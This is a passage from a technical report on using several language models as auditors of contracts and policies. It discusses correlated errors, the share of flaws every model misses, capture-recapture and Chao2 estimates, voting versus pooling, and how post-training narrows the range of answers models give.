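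The same thing happens with five auditors. In every row of this table, each auditor finds about half of the 100 flaws, the correlation between any two is 0.54, and the effective number for five auditors is 1.6.

| Chance that each auditor finds a flaw | Flaws that all five miss | Flaws that all of fifty would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for 60 flaws, 5% for 40 flaws | 31 | 3 |
| 95% for 40 flaws, 20% for 60 flaws | 20 | 0 |
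| 77% for 65 flaws, zero for 35 flaws | 35 | 35 |

A buyer who knew only the recall and the correlations could not tell which row applied. The top and bottom rows differ little with five auditors but a lot with fifty. Running more audits of the same kind will eventually find most of the missed flaws if they are just hard to find, but it wastes money if the models can't find them at all.

The bottom row is a case of what Chen calls a common shock. Suppose every model misses a share π of the flaws, and each model independently misses a share a of the rest. Then the share that all m models miss is π + (1 − π)·aᵐ. As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving π. Chen proves that a standard statistical model fitted to the same pairwise correlation would predict that the all-miss rate falls to zero, so its underestimate gets worse as the group grows. Chen also found that predictions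 of this kind were too low for real models on open-ended problems in mathematics and programming.

The remedy is to measure the all-miss rate, the share of flaws that every auditor misses, directly on documents with known flaws. This takes more flaws than one might expect. Even if the auditors together found all 30 flaws in a test, the true all-miss rate could still be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence). Measuring the rate on real contracts is harder because their flaws aren't known in advance.

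### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't see, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some deer, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about half of the herd. With n1 animals in the first batch, n2 in the second and m in both, the estimated total is n1 × n2 / m.

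Software engineers borrowed the idea for inspections, treating defects as the animals and inspectors as the traps. If two inspectors find mostly the same defects, few others should remain.

In the 100-flaw example, two auditors find 50 flaws each and have 38.5 in common, so together they find 61.5 of the 100. The total estimated from their overlap is 50 × 50 / 38.5, or about 65, which makes the audit look 95% complete when 38.5 flaws remain.

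The estimate is wrong because the method uses 77% as the second auditor's recall, which is the share of flaws on the first auditor's list that the second auditor also found. Its actual recall is 50%. It did better on that list because almost all the flaws on it were easy to find.

According to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, a two-sample estimate assumes that the population stays the same, no marks are lost or misread, the samples are independent, and every member has the same chance of capture. A contract stays the same while auditors read it, but the other assumptions are doubtful for rule audits. The last two are also connected. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains that unequal chances of capture are enough to create positive dependence between lists.

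Two auditors alone can't reveal this dependence. They supply only three counts (the flaws both found and those each found alone), and the method uses all three to estimate the total and each auditor's recall, leaving none to test whether the auditors were independent. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count cases of a disease from several registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives an example in which the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis in one database often also report the case to another. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, and checking for it requires at least one more source.

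Planting flaws doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a contract has 100 real flaws and the drafters plant 20 more that are easy to find. If an auditor finds 16 of the planted flaws and 50 of the real ones, the drafters would put its recall at 80% and estimate that the contract has about 63 real flaws. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) report in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that software engineers had this problem when they seeded programs with defects, because it was hard to make artificial defects that resembled natural ones.

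Briand and colleagues also tested capture-recapture on documents with known defects. Software professionals at a NASA center had individually inspected requirements documents, including one that described a cash machine in 17 pages and contained 29 defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough. These inspectors were people with varied experience, so the problem isn't limited to language models. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, likewise attributes underestimates to assumptions that don't hold for software.

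A bad estimate can also look as precise as a good one. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. In one simulation, three logs lost records at random, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true count about 95% of the time. Theodoro then raised the losses by a fifth, but only for actions that one of the logs could never record. The interval was hardly any wider, but it now contained the true count just 19% of the time.

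In Theodoro's test with real losses, two logs that went down in the same outages gave an interval containing the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. When a record of the system's final state was added, which failed for different reasons, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of problems with their data.) Contracts differ from logs, but the same reasoning suggests that a second language model may miss the same flaws as the first, and that a check that fails for different reasons would help more.

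Estimates can also be too high when auditors specialize, or when whoever merges the findings misses that two reports describe the same flaw. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an earlier attempt to count citations by searching once for labels and once for names. The two searches overlapped little because an author needs only one way to cite something, which inflated the estimated total. A company that told one model to look for loopholes and another to look for contradictions would have the same problem.

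### A rough estimate for the ten privacy policies

An estimator called Chao2, after the statistician Anne Chao, can handle more than two auditors and flaws of unequal difficulty. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species live in an area after several surveys. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give the formula as

D + ((T − 1)/T) × Q1² / (2·Q2)

For rule audits, T is the number of audits and D is the number of different flaws they found. Q1 is the number of flaws that exactly one audit found, and Q2 is the number that exactly two found. The audits nearly missed the flaws counted in Q1. If Q1 is large and Q2 is small, the audits probably missed many other flaws entirely.

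When all flaws are equally easy to find, putting the expected counts into the formula gives exactly the expected number of unfound flaws. When some are harder to find, the formula gives that number or less, so Chao2 estimates a lower bound. *STADS* (2018), which applies the estimator to automated software testing, gives a looser condition for accuracy, namely that the unfound items are about as easy to detect as those found once.

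For the five auditors in the 100-flaw example, the expected counts are 69 flaws found, 8.5 of them by exactly one auditor (Q1) and 3.9 by exactly two (Q2). Chao2 estimates a total of about 76, which is better than 65 but still 24 short. If 35 of the flaws were impossible for any auditor to find, as in the bottom row of the table, the estimate would be 65 and the audit would look complete, because those flaws would add nothing to Q1 or Q2.

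Aryal and colleagues did not estimate how many contradictions their privacy policies contained, but Chao2 gives a rough estimate from their counts. The four audits found 18 real contradictions, 15 of which turned up in only one audit each. If the other three each turned up in exactly two, the formula gives 18 + 0.75 × 15²/(2 × 3), or about 46 contradictions. On that estimate, the four audits found 39% of them.

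The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts. The totals for the separate audits suggest that one of the three contradictions was actually found in three audits, which would make Q2 equal to 2 and raise the estimate to about 60.

The calculation assumes that the researchers judged and merged the reports correctly, that the audits were independent, and that each audit had the same chance of finding a given contradiction. The four audits probably weren't independent, because they used only two models and all looked for the same kind of problem. If audits tend to find the same contradictions, more of the findings are repeats, which raises Q2 relative to Q1 and lowers the estimate. Specialization would raise the estimate, for example if GPT-5.2 and Gemini each tended to find contradictions that the other missed. With so few counts, the estimate of 46 suggests that many contradictions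 probably remain, but it is too imprecise to show how many.

### Voting and pooling

An institution with several auditors can take a majority vote, or it can pool all their findings and have people check the list. Correlation between the auditors affects the two methods differently.

A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the voters are right. Suppose five reviewers decide whether each of 100 reported flaws is real, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on about 94 reports. Now suppose 75 of the reports are clear and 25 are tricky, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of being right on a clear report and a 35% chance on a tricky one. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.42, and the majority is right on only about 81 reports, barely more than a single reviewer. All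 five are wrong on only about 3 reports, so for most of the majority's mistakes, at least one reviewer was right but outvoted. Kohli's panel of nine judges likewise did little or no better than its best member.

Voting is a poor way to search for flaws. In the 100-flaw example, keeping only the flaws that at least three of the five auditors report would leave about 57, practically all of them easy. Pooling all their reports would leave 69. If the misses were independent, voting would keep 50 flaws and pooling 97. Correlation improves the voting result here because independent auditors who each find half of the flaws gain nothing from a majority rule, but it shortens the pooled list by 28 flaws.

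Chen shows that a method that ends by choosing one model's answer, such as voting, cannot be right more often than 100% minus the all-miss rate. Pooling the auditors' findings brings recall up to the same limit if people judge every report correctly. The only flaws lost are then those that every auditor misses, however strongly pairs of auditors are correlated.

Pooling reports also means that people must read every false one. Suppose each auditor in the 100-flaw example also makes 50 false reports. The fifth auditor then adds about 2 real flaws to the pooled list and as many as 50 false ones. Correlation saves some work, because when several auditors make the same false report, merging leaves only one to check. In the privacy-policy study, pooling added 11 real contradictions to those found by the best single audit, along with about 80 more false reports.

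Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the same trade-off with computer programs. The test set had 110 faulty programs, which passed the tests the auditor could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 correct programs, which passed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on a single reading. Pooling eight readings raised this to 30%, but the readings would have caught about 60% if they had missed faults independently. Pooling them also flagged 16% of the correct programs. Pooling 20 readings from three families of auditor caught 48% of the faulty programs and flagged 36% of the correct ones.

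That left 57 faulty programs that none of the 20 readings had flagged. Two language models later reviewed these and agreed that in 44 cases the specification allowed answers other than the one the hidden tests expected. Such cases raise the measured all-miss rate, although no auditor could have learned the expected answer by reading the specification more carefully.

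## When language models are wrong, are they wrong together?

To find out whether models fail on the same things, researchers mostly use questions with known answers, such as exam questions. They can mark every model's answers, then count the questions that two models, or all of them, got wrong.

On these tests, models share far more errors than they would if their errors were independent. The proportion of questions that every model gets wrong varies more, from zero to about one in eight, and depends heavily on whether the question lists possible answers.

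### The same wrong answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models with the same provider or a similar architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

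The overlap is smaller as a share of all questions, because two models don't often both fail. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kim's finding that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of questions on one leaderboard and 17.7% on the other.

Such comparisons need to account for accuracy, because two models that each get 90% of questions right must agree on at least 80% of them, however different their mistakes are. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore use a similarity measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A more capable model still makes fewer errors, but another capable model is less likely to catch them.

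A test on Colombian law shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without internet access 305 questions with four options each. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 models was correct on only 84.3%, although at least one model was correct on 98.4%. The vote was therefore wrong on about 43 questions that at least one model had answered correctly.

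The weaker models can't explain the result. Two of the 15 scored below 60%, but the average was 75%. If 15 models with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also report that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They don't explain how they calculated this average, and it may overstate how much the models agree. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would score 67% on average. The 87% is well above that, but it isn't comparable with Kim's 60%.

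The researchers then grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. This put Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same developer. The grouping is limited evidence of shared errors, because the calculation also counted matching right answers, so accurate models would tend to group together anyway.

### Nine judges and three forecasters

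Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model labeled whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

The average error correlation between two models was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. This effective number was 2.4 and 2.5 on two other sets of 1,000 questions, and 2.0 when the models had to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature changed the original 2.2 by at most 0.03. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9, which means their errors became slightly more alike.

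All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9%) were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same quality would be wrong on only about 0.02% of the pairs they all agreed on.

Kohli also estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, roughly twice the figure for models. But for each question, Kohli drew ten labels from the pool of human labels and treated them as a panel, so no panel of people answered the whole set.

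The comparison also favors people, because the annotators' own majority decided what counted as correct. If most of them made the same mistake, it was treated as the correct answer, and a model that avoided it was marked wrong. The method therefore can't detect a blind spot that most people share. Careless mistakes by individual annotators would also lower the correlation between them without making them better judges. The figures show that people disagree with one another more than models do, but this is weak evidence that a human panel would miss fewer things.

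The correlation was even higher in a forecasting study. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes, and asked for the probability of a yes. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

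Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". But the human range comes from earlier research on other forecasts, and Spiro's definition of error raises the correlation. Each model's error includes the outcome, which is the same for all three, so the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were independent. For example, if two forecasters draw their probabilities at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the questions resolve as yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86.

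The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also found that the models' biases by topic closely matched those of Metaculus users on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release. That would fit with models learning human biases from their training text. However, the match rests on only five topics and disappeared in the smaller set of later questions.

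Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the forecasters. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, the forecasters' predictions moved towards the models', but movement towards the true outcome explained most of the shift. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence.

### Questions that every model misses

When findings from several models are pooled, the correlation between their errors matters less than the all-miss rate, the share of problems that every model gets wrong. Chen measured this rate directly, with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%.

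The observed rate was therefore about two and a half times what the average correlation implied. It is based on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology, and at least one model answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the answer options and asked 18 models to answer the same questions in their own words. Every model gave a usable answer to 79 of the questions, and all 18 got the same 10 of those wrong (12.7%).

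| Questions | Form of answer | Models | Missed by every model | All-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science (Chen) | Multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | Multiple choice | 15 | 5 of 305 | 1.6% |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | One of three labels | 9 | 51 of 1,000 | 5.1% |
| Hardest mathematics (Chen) | Free form | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Mathematics (Chen) | Free form | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
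| Competitive programming (Chen) | Free form | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate science (Chen) | Free form | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

The rows differ in difficulty and in the number of models, so only the two science rows come close to a controlled comparison. Even there, the free-form test used fewer models, which makes it more likely that all of them fail. But the change of format clearly mattered. Eleven models took both versions, and their average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

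Guessing explains much of the difference. If 18 models each picked one of four options at random, they would all miss a given question only about once in 180 tries, and 52 models would practically never all miss it. A large group of models will all miss a multiple-choice question only if a wrong option attracts nearly all of them, so an all-miss rate of zero is little evidence of what the models know.

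The options also suggest ideas. A model that would never have thought of the right answer may recognize it in a list.

The free-form result bears most on rule audits because the auditor isn't given a list of possible flaws to choose from. A model would probably see the problem in the shop's returns policy if asked whether the 14 days for canceling a game can run out before the game unlocks. A model asked only to find flaws in the policy has to think of games that customers buy before release, and it can't do that by guessing. An audit against a checklist, such as Article 13 of the GDPR, is closer to multiple choice.

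The 12.7% is less certain than the mathematics figure, because five language models marked the answers. The rate rose to 24.1% when Chen counted an answer as right only if all five markers accepted it, and fell to 3.8% when one was enough. Some questions may also have become vaguer without their options. But the true rate may be higher, because Chen had to leave out 51 questions to which at least one model gave no complete answer, and these tended to be harder.

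The Colombian test points the same way, although it gives no all-miss rate for free-form answers. Besides the multiple-choice questions, Manrique and colleagues asked 737 questions that the models had to answer in writing. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it matched an expert's. No model averaged more than 0.45. (The score takes off points for missing or extra content, so this doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right.)

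Seven of the ten hardest questions asked for an exact fact, either which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a statute covers some point. The hardest asked who wrote a ruling from 2025, and the 15 models scored an average of 0.04 on it. Such failures could easily occur in audits too. If the prompt leaves out the statute that limits a fee and no model recalls it, every audit will miss an unlawful fee for the same reason.

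### Would a different supplier help?

The evidence suggests that an institution gets only a little protection against shared errors by buying its second auditor from another developer.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false claims and compared the models in pairs. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs, whose models came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second method of measurement, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

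The correlation fell much more than the joint errors because only about half of the joint errors come from correlation, and the rest come from each model's own error rate. Joint errors varied far more between individual pairs than between the averages, ranging from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. A buyer would therefore learn more from testing particular pairs than from knowing who made the models.

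These figures come from probes, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They don't directly show what would happen with written answers, though the error correlation across all pairs was similar for one-word answers (0.25) and probes (0.28).

Kohli's judges did answer in words, and the developer mattered little for them too. The correlation was about 0.44 for the two pairs from the same developer and averaged 0.39 for the others. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9.

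Using a different model seems to help more than running the same one again. On a broad set of knowledge questions, Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. With three answers each, a group of different models beat one repeated model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

### When agreement is a good sign

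*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that agreement between models can work very well as a check, though it would be nearly worthless if the models shared most of their errors. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer became the final answer.

The jury correctly answered 57% of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Taking the most common of 12 answers from a single model got 37% right, and letting that model grade its own 12 answers got 30%. The model had produced at least one correct answer to only 57% of the problems, so no way of choosing among its answers could have done better than the jury.

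Liu also measured a "shared-error floor", the share of questions on which every model in the jury gives the same wrong answer. It was between 0% and 4% on five mathematics tests, and 3% on graduate-level science. These rates are low, but the floor is narrower than the all-miss rate because it excludes questions on which the models all fail but give different wrong answers. In mathematics many wrong answers are possible, so models that all fail often disagree, and the user can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong.

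On MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question, the floor was 14.3%. Liu attributes this to wrong answers coinciding when there are many options, but more options should make chance matches rarer. A scoring fault may be a better explanation. The jury got only 46% of these questions right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of Liu's usual panel, scored 85% alone in Chen's sample from the same test. If Liu's software sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, unanimous correct verdicts would look like shared errors.

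*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) also gives a more moderate picture. It tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, to see whether the same people would lose out under every model and have nowhere else to turn. Such systematic exclusion was rare, although the models were noticeably similar. Changing the prompt also produced some variety within a single model.

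This fits with the other results. With 50 models, including some very small ones, a single model with a different answer is enough to prevent a unanimous error. That does little to protect an institution that uses only one or two of them, and the model with the different answer may be one that nobody would choose for legal work.

### Hard questions and bad answer keys

Some of the correlation may come from questions that would be hard for anyone, not from the models' resemblance to one another.

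Kohli tried to measure how much difficulty contributed by sorting the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. Within each group, Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates as the real ones but independent errors. The simulated judges' majority vote was right on 94% of the pairs, compared with 72% for the real panel. Difficulty, measured this way, explained only 7% of the shortfall. With ten groups instead of three, it explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the set of questions.

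Human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard. A pair of sentences can be easy for people but hard for every model, and Kohli's method would leave the resulting correlation unexplained. The data show some sign of this, since the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Bad answer keys can also make models seem to fail together, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. In the Colombian test, every model missed the same five questions. The researchers attribute three of these misses to a document the models never received, an ambiguous question and a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and models tended to choose a concrete option instead. Of the 51 sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 22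 had an official label that fewer than half of the annotators had chosen.

Faulty answer keys probably make the published all-miss rates somewhat too high, but models also share errors on questions with sound answers. Gorbett and colleagues included simple factual statements, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", whose truth is rarely in doubt. The models' errors on these still had a correlation of 0.28. For the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose reference solution passed the same tests that the models' programs had to pass. All 18 models still failed the same 5 of the 63 problems.

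### From answering questions to searching a text

These results apply most directly when a second model checks the flaws that a first model reported. Deciding whether two clauses contradict each other is close to what Kohli's nine judges did with pairs of sentences. Their shared errors leaned toward false contradictions. In about half of the 51 pairs that all nine got wrong, the models reported a contradiction where the annotators found none, although real contradictions made up only a sixth of all the pairs.

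A second model might therefore approve many of the false contradictions that filled the privacy-policy audits.

A model auditing a document must first decide which clauses and situations to examine. It can miss a flaw because it never considers the relevant case, or because it considers the case and judges it wrongly. Tests with known questions measure only the second kind of error, because the questions specify what to consider.

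Overlooked cases could make audits more or less alike. Models may all miss the same clause because nothing in its wording looks odd. But a long contract has many clauses to examine, and different audits may focus on different ones by chance.

When models get a mathematics problem wrong, they can give different answers, and that disagreement shows that some of them are mistaken. But if four models overlook the unreleased game in the returns policy, even for different reasons, none of their lists will include it, so comparing the lists won't reveal the omission. Liu's results therefore support using agreement to check a reported flaw, but they don't support assuming a contract is sound because several models found no flaws.

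The all-miss rates in the table aren't estimates for rule audits either. Most of them come from giving each model one attempt at each question, whereas an institution can pool the findings of many runs and may miss less as a result. But audits may also be harder than exams. An exam question has one answer, and it is clear that there is something to find. A contract may have dozens of flaws, and a model can stop after reporting the obvious ones.

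Researchers could find out whether models overlook flaws or misjudge them by testing the same planted flaws in two ways. They would first ask each model to search the whole document, then ask about each altered clause directly, mixing in sound clauses to catch models that object to everything. If every model misses a flaw in the search but recognizes it when asked directly, the models are all overlooking it, and a better prompt or checklist might fix that. If every model misses it both times, an institution that relies on them needs a different kind of auditor. Researchers could use the planted flaws in CLAUSE and Legal Zero-Days for this test.

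## Does RLHF narrow what a model looks for?

Language models from different developers might overlook the same flaws because their post-training is similar. People usually suspect RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In theory, RLHF can turn a mild preference for one kind of answer into near-certainty. A model might then keep reporting the flaws that raters liked to read about and rarely mention others.

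Post-trained models often give less varied answers. But fine-tuning on examples can narrow a model's answers more than preference training does, and some models give more varied answers than people do. None of the studies below tested whether a model with narrower answers finds fewer flaws in a rule.

### How a small preference grows

In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The aim is to maximize

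average reward − β × KL

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. The penalty weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this drift.

At the best possible balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

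new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a user asks a model for the worst flaw in the shop's returns policy. Before RLHF, the model names the ambiguity in "opened" 50% of the time, the contradiction between the right to cancel and the ban on returns 30%, and the loophole for games that unlock too late 20%. The reward model scores these answers 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and the penalty weight is 0.1.

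| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward / 0.1) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 1.0 | 11,013 | 92.3% |
| Contradiction | 30% | 0.8 | 894 | 7.5% |
| Loophole | 20% | 0.5 | 30 | 0.25% |

The chance that the loophole turns up at least once in 20 samples falls from 99% to 5%, and the user would need about 1,850 samples to get back to 99%. This happens even though the reward model scored the loophole as a less good answer rather than a wrong one.

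These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the penalty weight. At a weight of 1, the loophole would still have a 14% probability, while at 0.01 practically every answer would name the ambiguity. A model asked for a list of flaws may still name the loophole, though, because the formula applies to whole answers and raters may well prefer a list that includes it.

Researchers call this kind of narrowing mode collapse, but they disagree about what counts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same kind of objective causes it with common settings. Both descriptions fit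 the example, because the model could still mention the loophole, but someone who draws 20 samples will probably never see it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that without a penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, if there is only one.

A developer could instead give every real flaw the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out on their project page that training then leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged, whatever the penalty weight. The ambiguity would stay two and a half times as likely as the loophole. This avoids further narrowing, but if the earlier stages of training left the model almost never mentioning a flaw, that flaw would stay rare compared with the others.

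### Why the majority's choice takes over

Rewards in RLHF usually come from people choosing between two answers, and people disagree. The standard method sets the reward gap between the answers to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing the logarithm by the penalty weight β raises the odds to the power 1/β, so when β is 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one.

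*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how an answer preferred by 80% of people can end up with a probability of 99.9999% in the trained model, if the starting model found both answers equally likely. Even a 60% majority would become about 98%. These figures use a penalty weight of 0.1, the top of the range the paper calls typical (0.01 to 0.1), and smaller weights would favor the majority answer even more.

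They also describe how this could hurt a search. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another. A model trained on these preferences may try the more popular technique every time, and so never solve a problem that needs the other. Similarly, if most raters prefer audits that begin by pointing out an undefined term, the model may rarely begin with any other flaw.

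Following the majority can be useful when disagreement comes from raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the data they used, and that much of this was probably noise. The majority is often better than one careless rater at judging whether a reported contradiction is real. But when two reported flaws are both real, following the majority hides one of them.

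Raters may also favor familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which people tended to prefer answers to which the starting model already gave a high probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. If this holds for audits, the reward would make models even more likely to report the familiar flaws they already favor. This would probably happen at every company whose raters have the same preference.

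Whether this narrowing creates a shared blind spot depends on which answers each developer rewards. In the returns-policy example, a second developer might reward the loophole most and the ambiguity least. Its model would then name the loophole 82% of the time, and an institution that used both models would see both flaws, even though each model is narrow.

### Which stage does the narrowing

Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) was an early test of this question. As Skobelev and colleagues describe it, RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single text and across different texts, but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions.

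*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared models with and without preference training on two simple tasks. In one, each model played 150 people and named the color it most associated with each of 199 words. In the other, it judged similarities, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The preference-trained models generally gave less diverse answers, though the pair built on Google's Gemma was an exception in some tests. In the color task, no model's answers were as varied as people's.

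Preference training had a clear but small effect on colors, about half a point on a scale where people scored 15.8. The models were also small, and four of the five pairs used preferences from an AI. The fifth used human feedback, but its model without that training gave so many invalid answers that the researchers excluded it. The study is therefore better evidence about preference training in general than about RLHF.

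Preference training may not be the main cause of the narrowing. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from stories and summaries to mathematics, and compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

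The table shows how much each stage changed the variety in meaning, as a percentage of the starting model's variety.

| Line of training | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think line was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked examples by two other AI models, which removed most of the variety before preference training began. The Instruct line started from that fine-tuned model and was trained further on examples from more sources, which restored some of the variety. Preference training then removed much more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line, which had little left.

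The preference training here was direct preference optimization (DPO), which is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning used answers that software could check, not human ratings, so neither line used RLHF in the strict sense.

The RL-Zero result also shows the limits of the formula. The models kept 93% of their variety even though their reinforcement learning had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The formula describes where training would end if it reached the optimum, and real training can stop well short of that. Variety can also survive because checkable rewards can give many different correct answers the same score. But the RL-Zero models were less accurate, solving only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

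Some of the variety that training removes is mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. In an audit, losing mistaken reports would improve precision without reducing recall, while losing correct but unusual ones would reduce recall.

Skobelev and colleagues show that narrowing isn't inevitable. They measured how often two answers to the same question match, and divided the rate for the model by the rate for people. Before fine-tuning, three of four small models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on three large social surveys, so they repeated themselves more than people did. On programming tasks, where the measure was structural similarity, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some model answers were more varied than the human ones.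 Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

This fits with the Olmo results if a fine-tuned model's answers vary about as much as the examples it was fine-tuned on, since examples from two AI teachers vary less than examples from thousands of people. A model fine-tuned on audits by many lawyers might therefore report about as wide a range of flaws as the lawyers do, and miss the flaws they all miss. If several developers fine-tune on answers from the same few AI models, their products could also become more alike even without RLHF.

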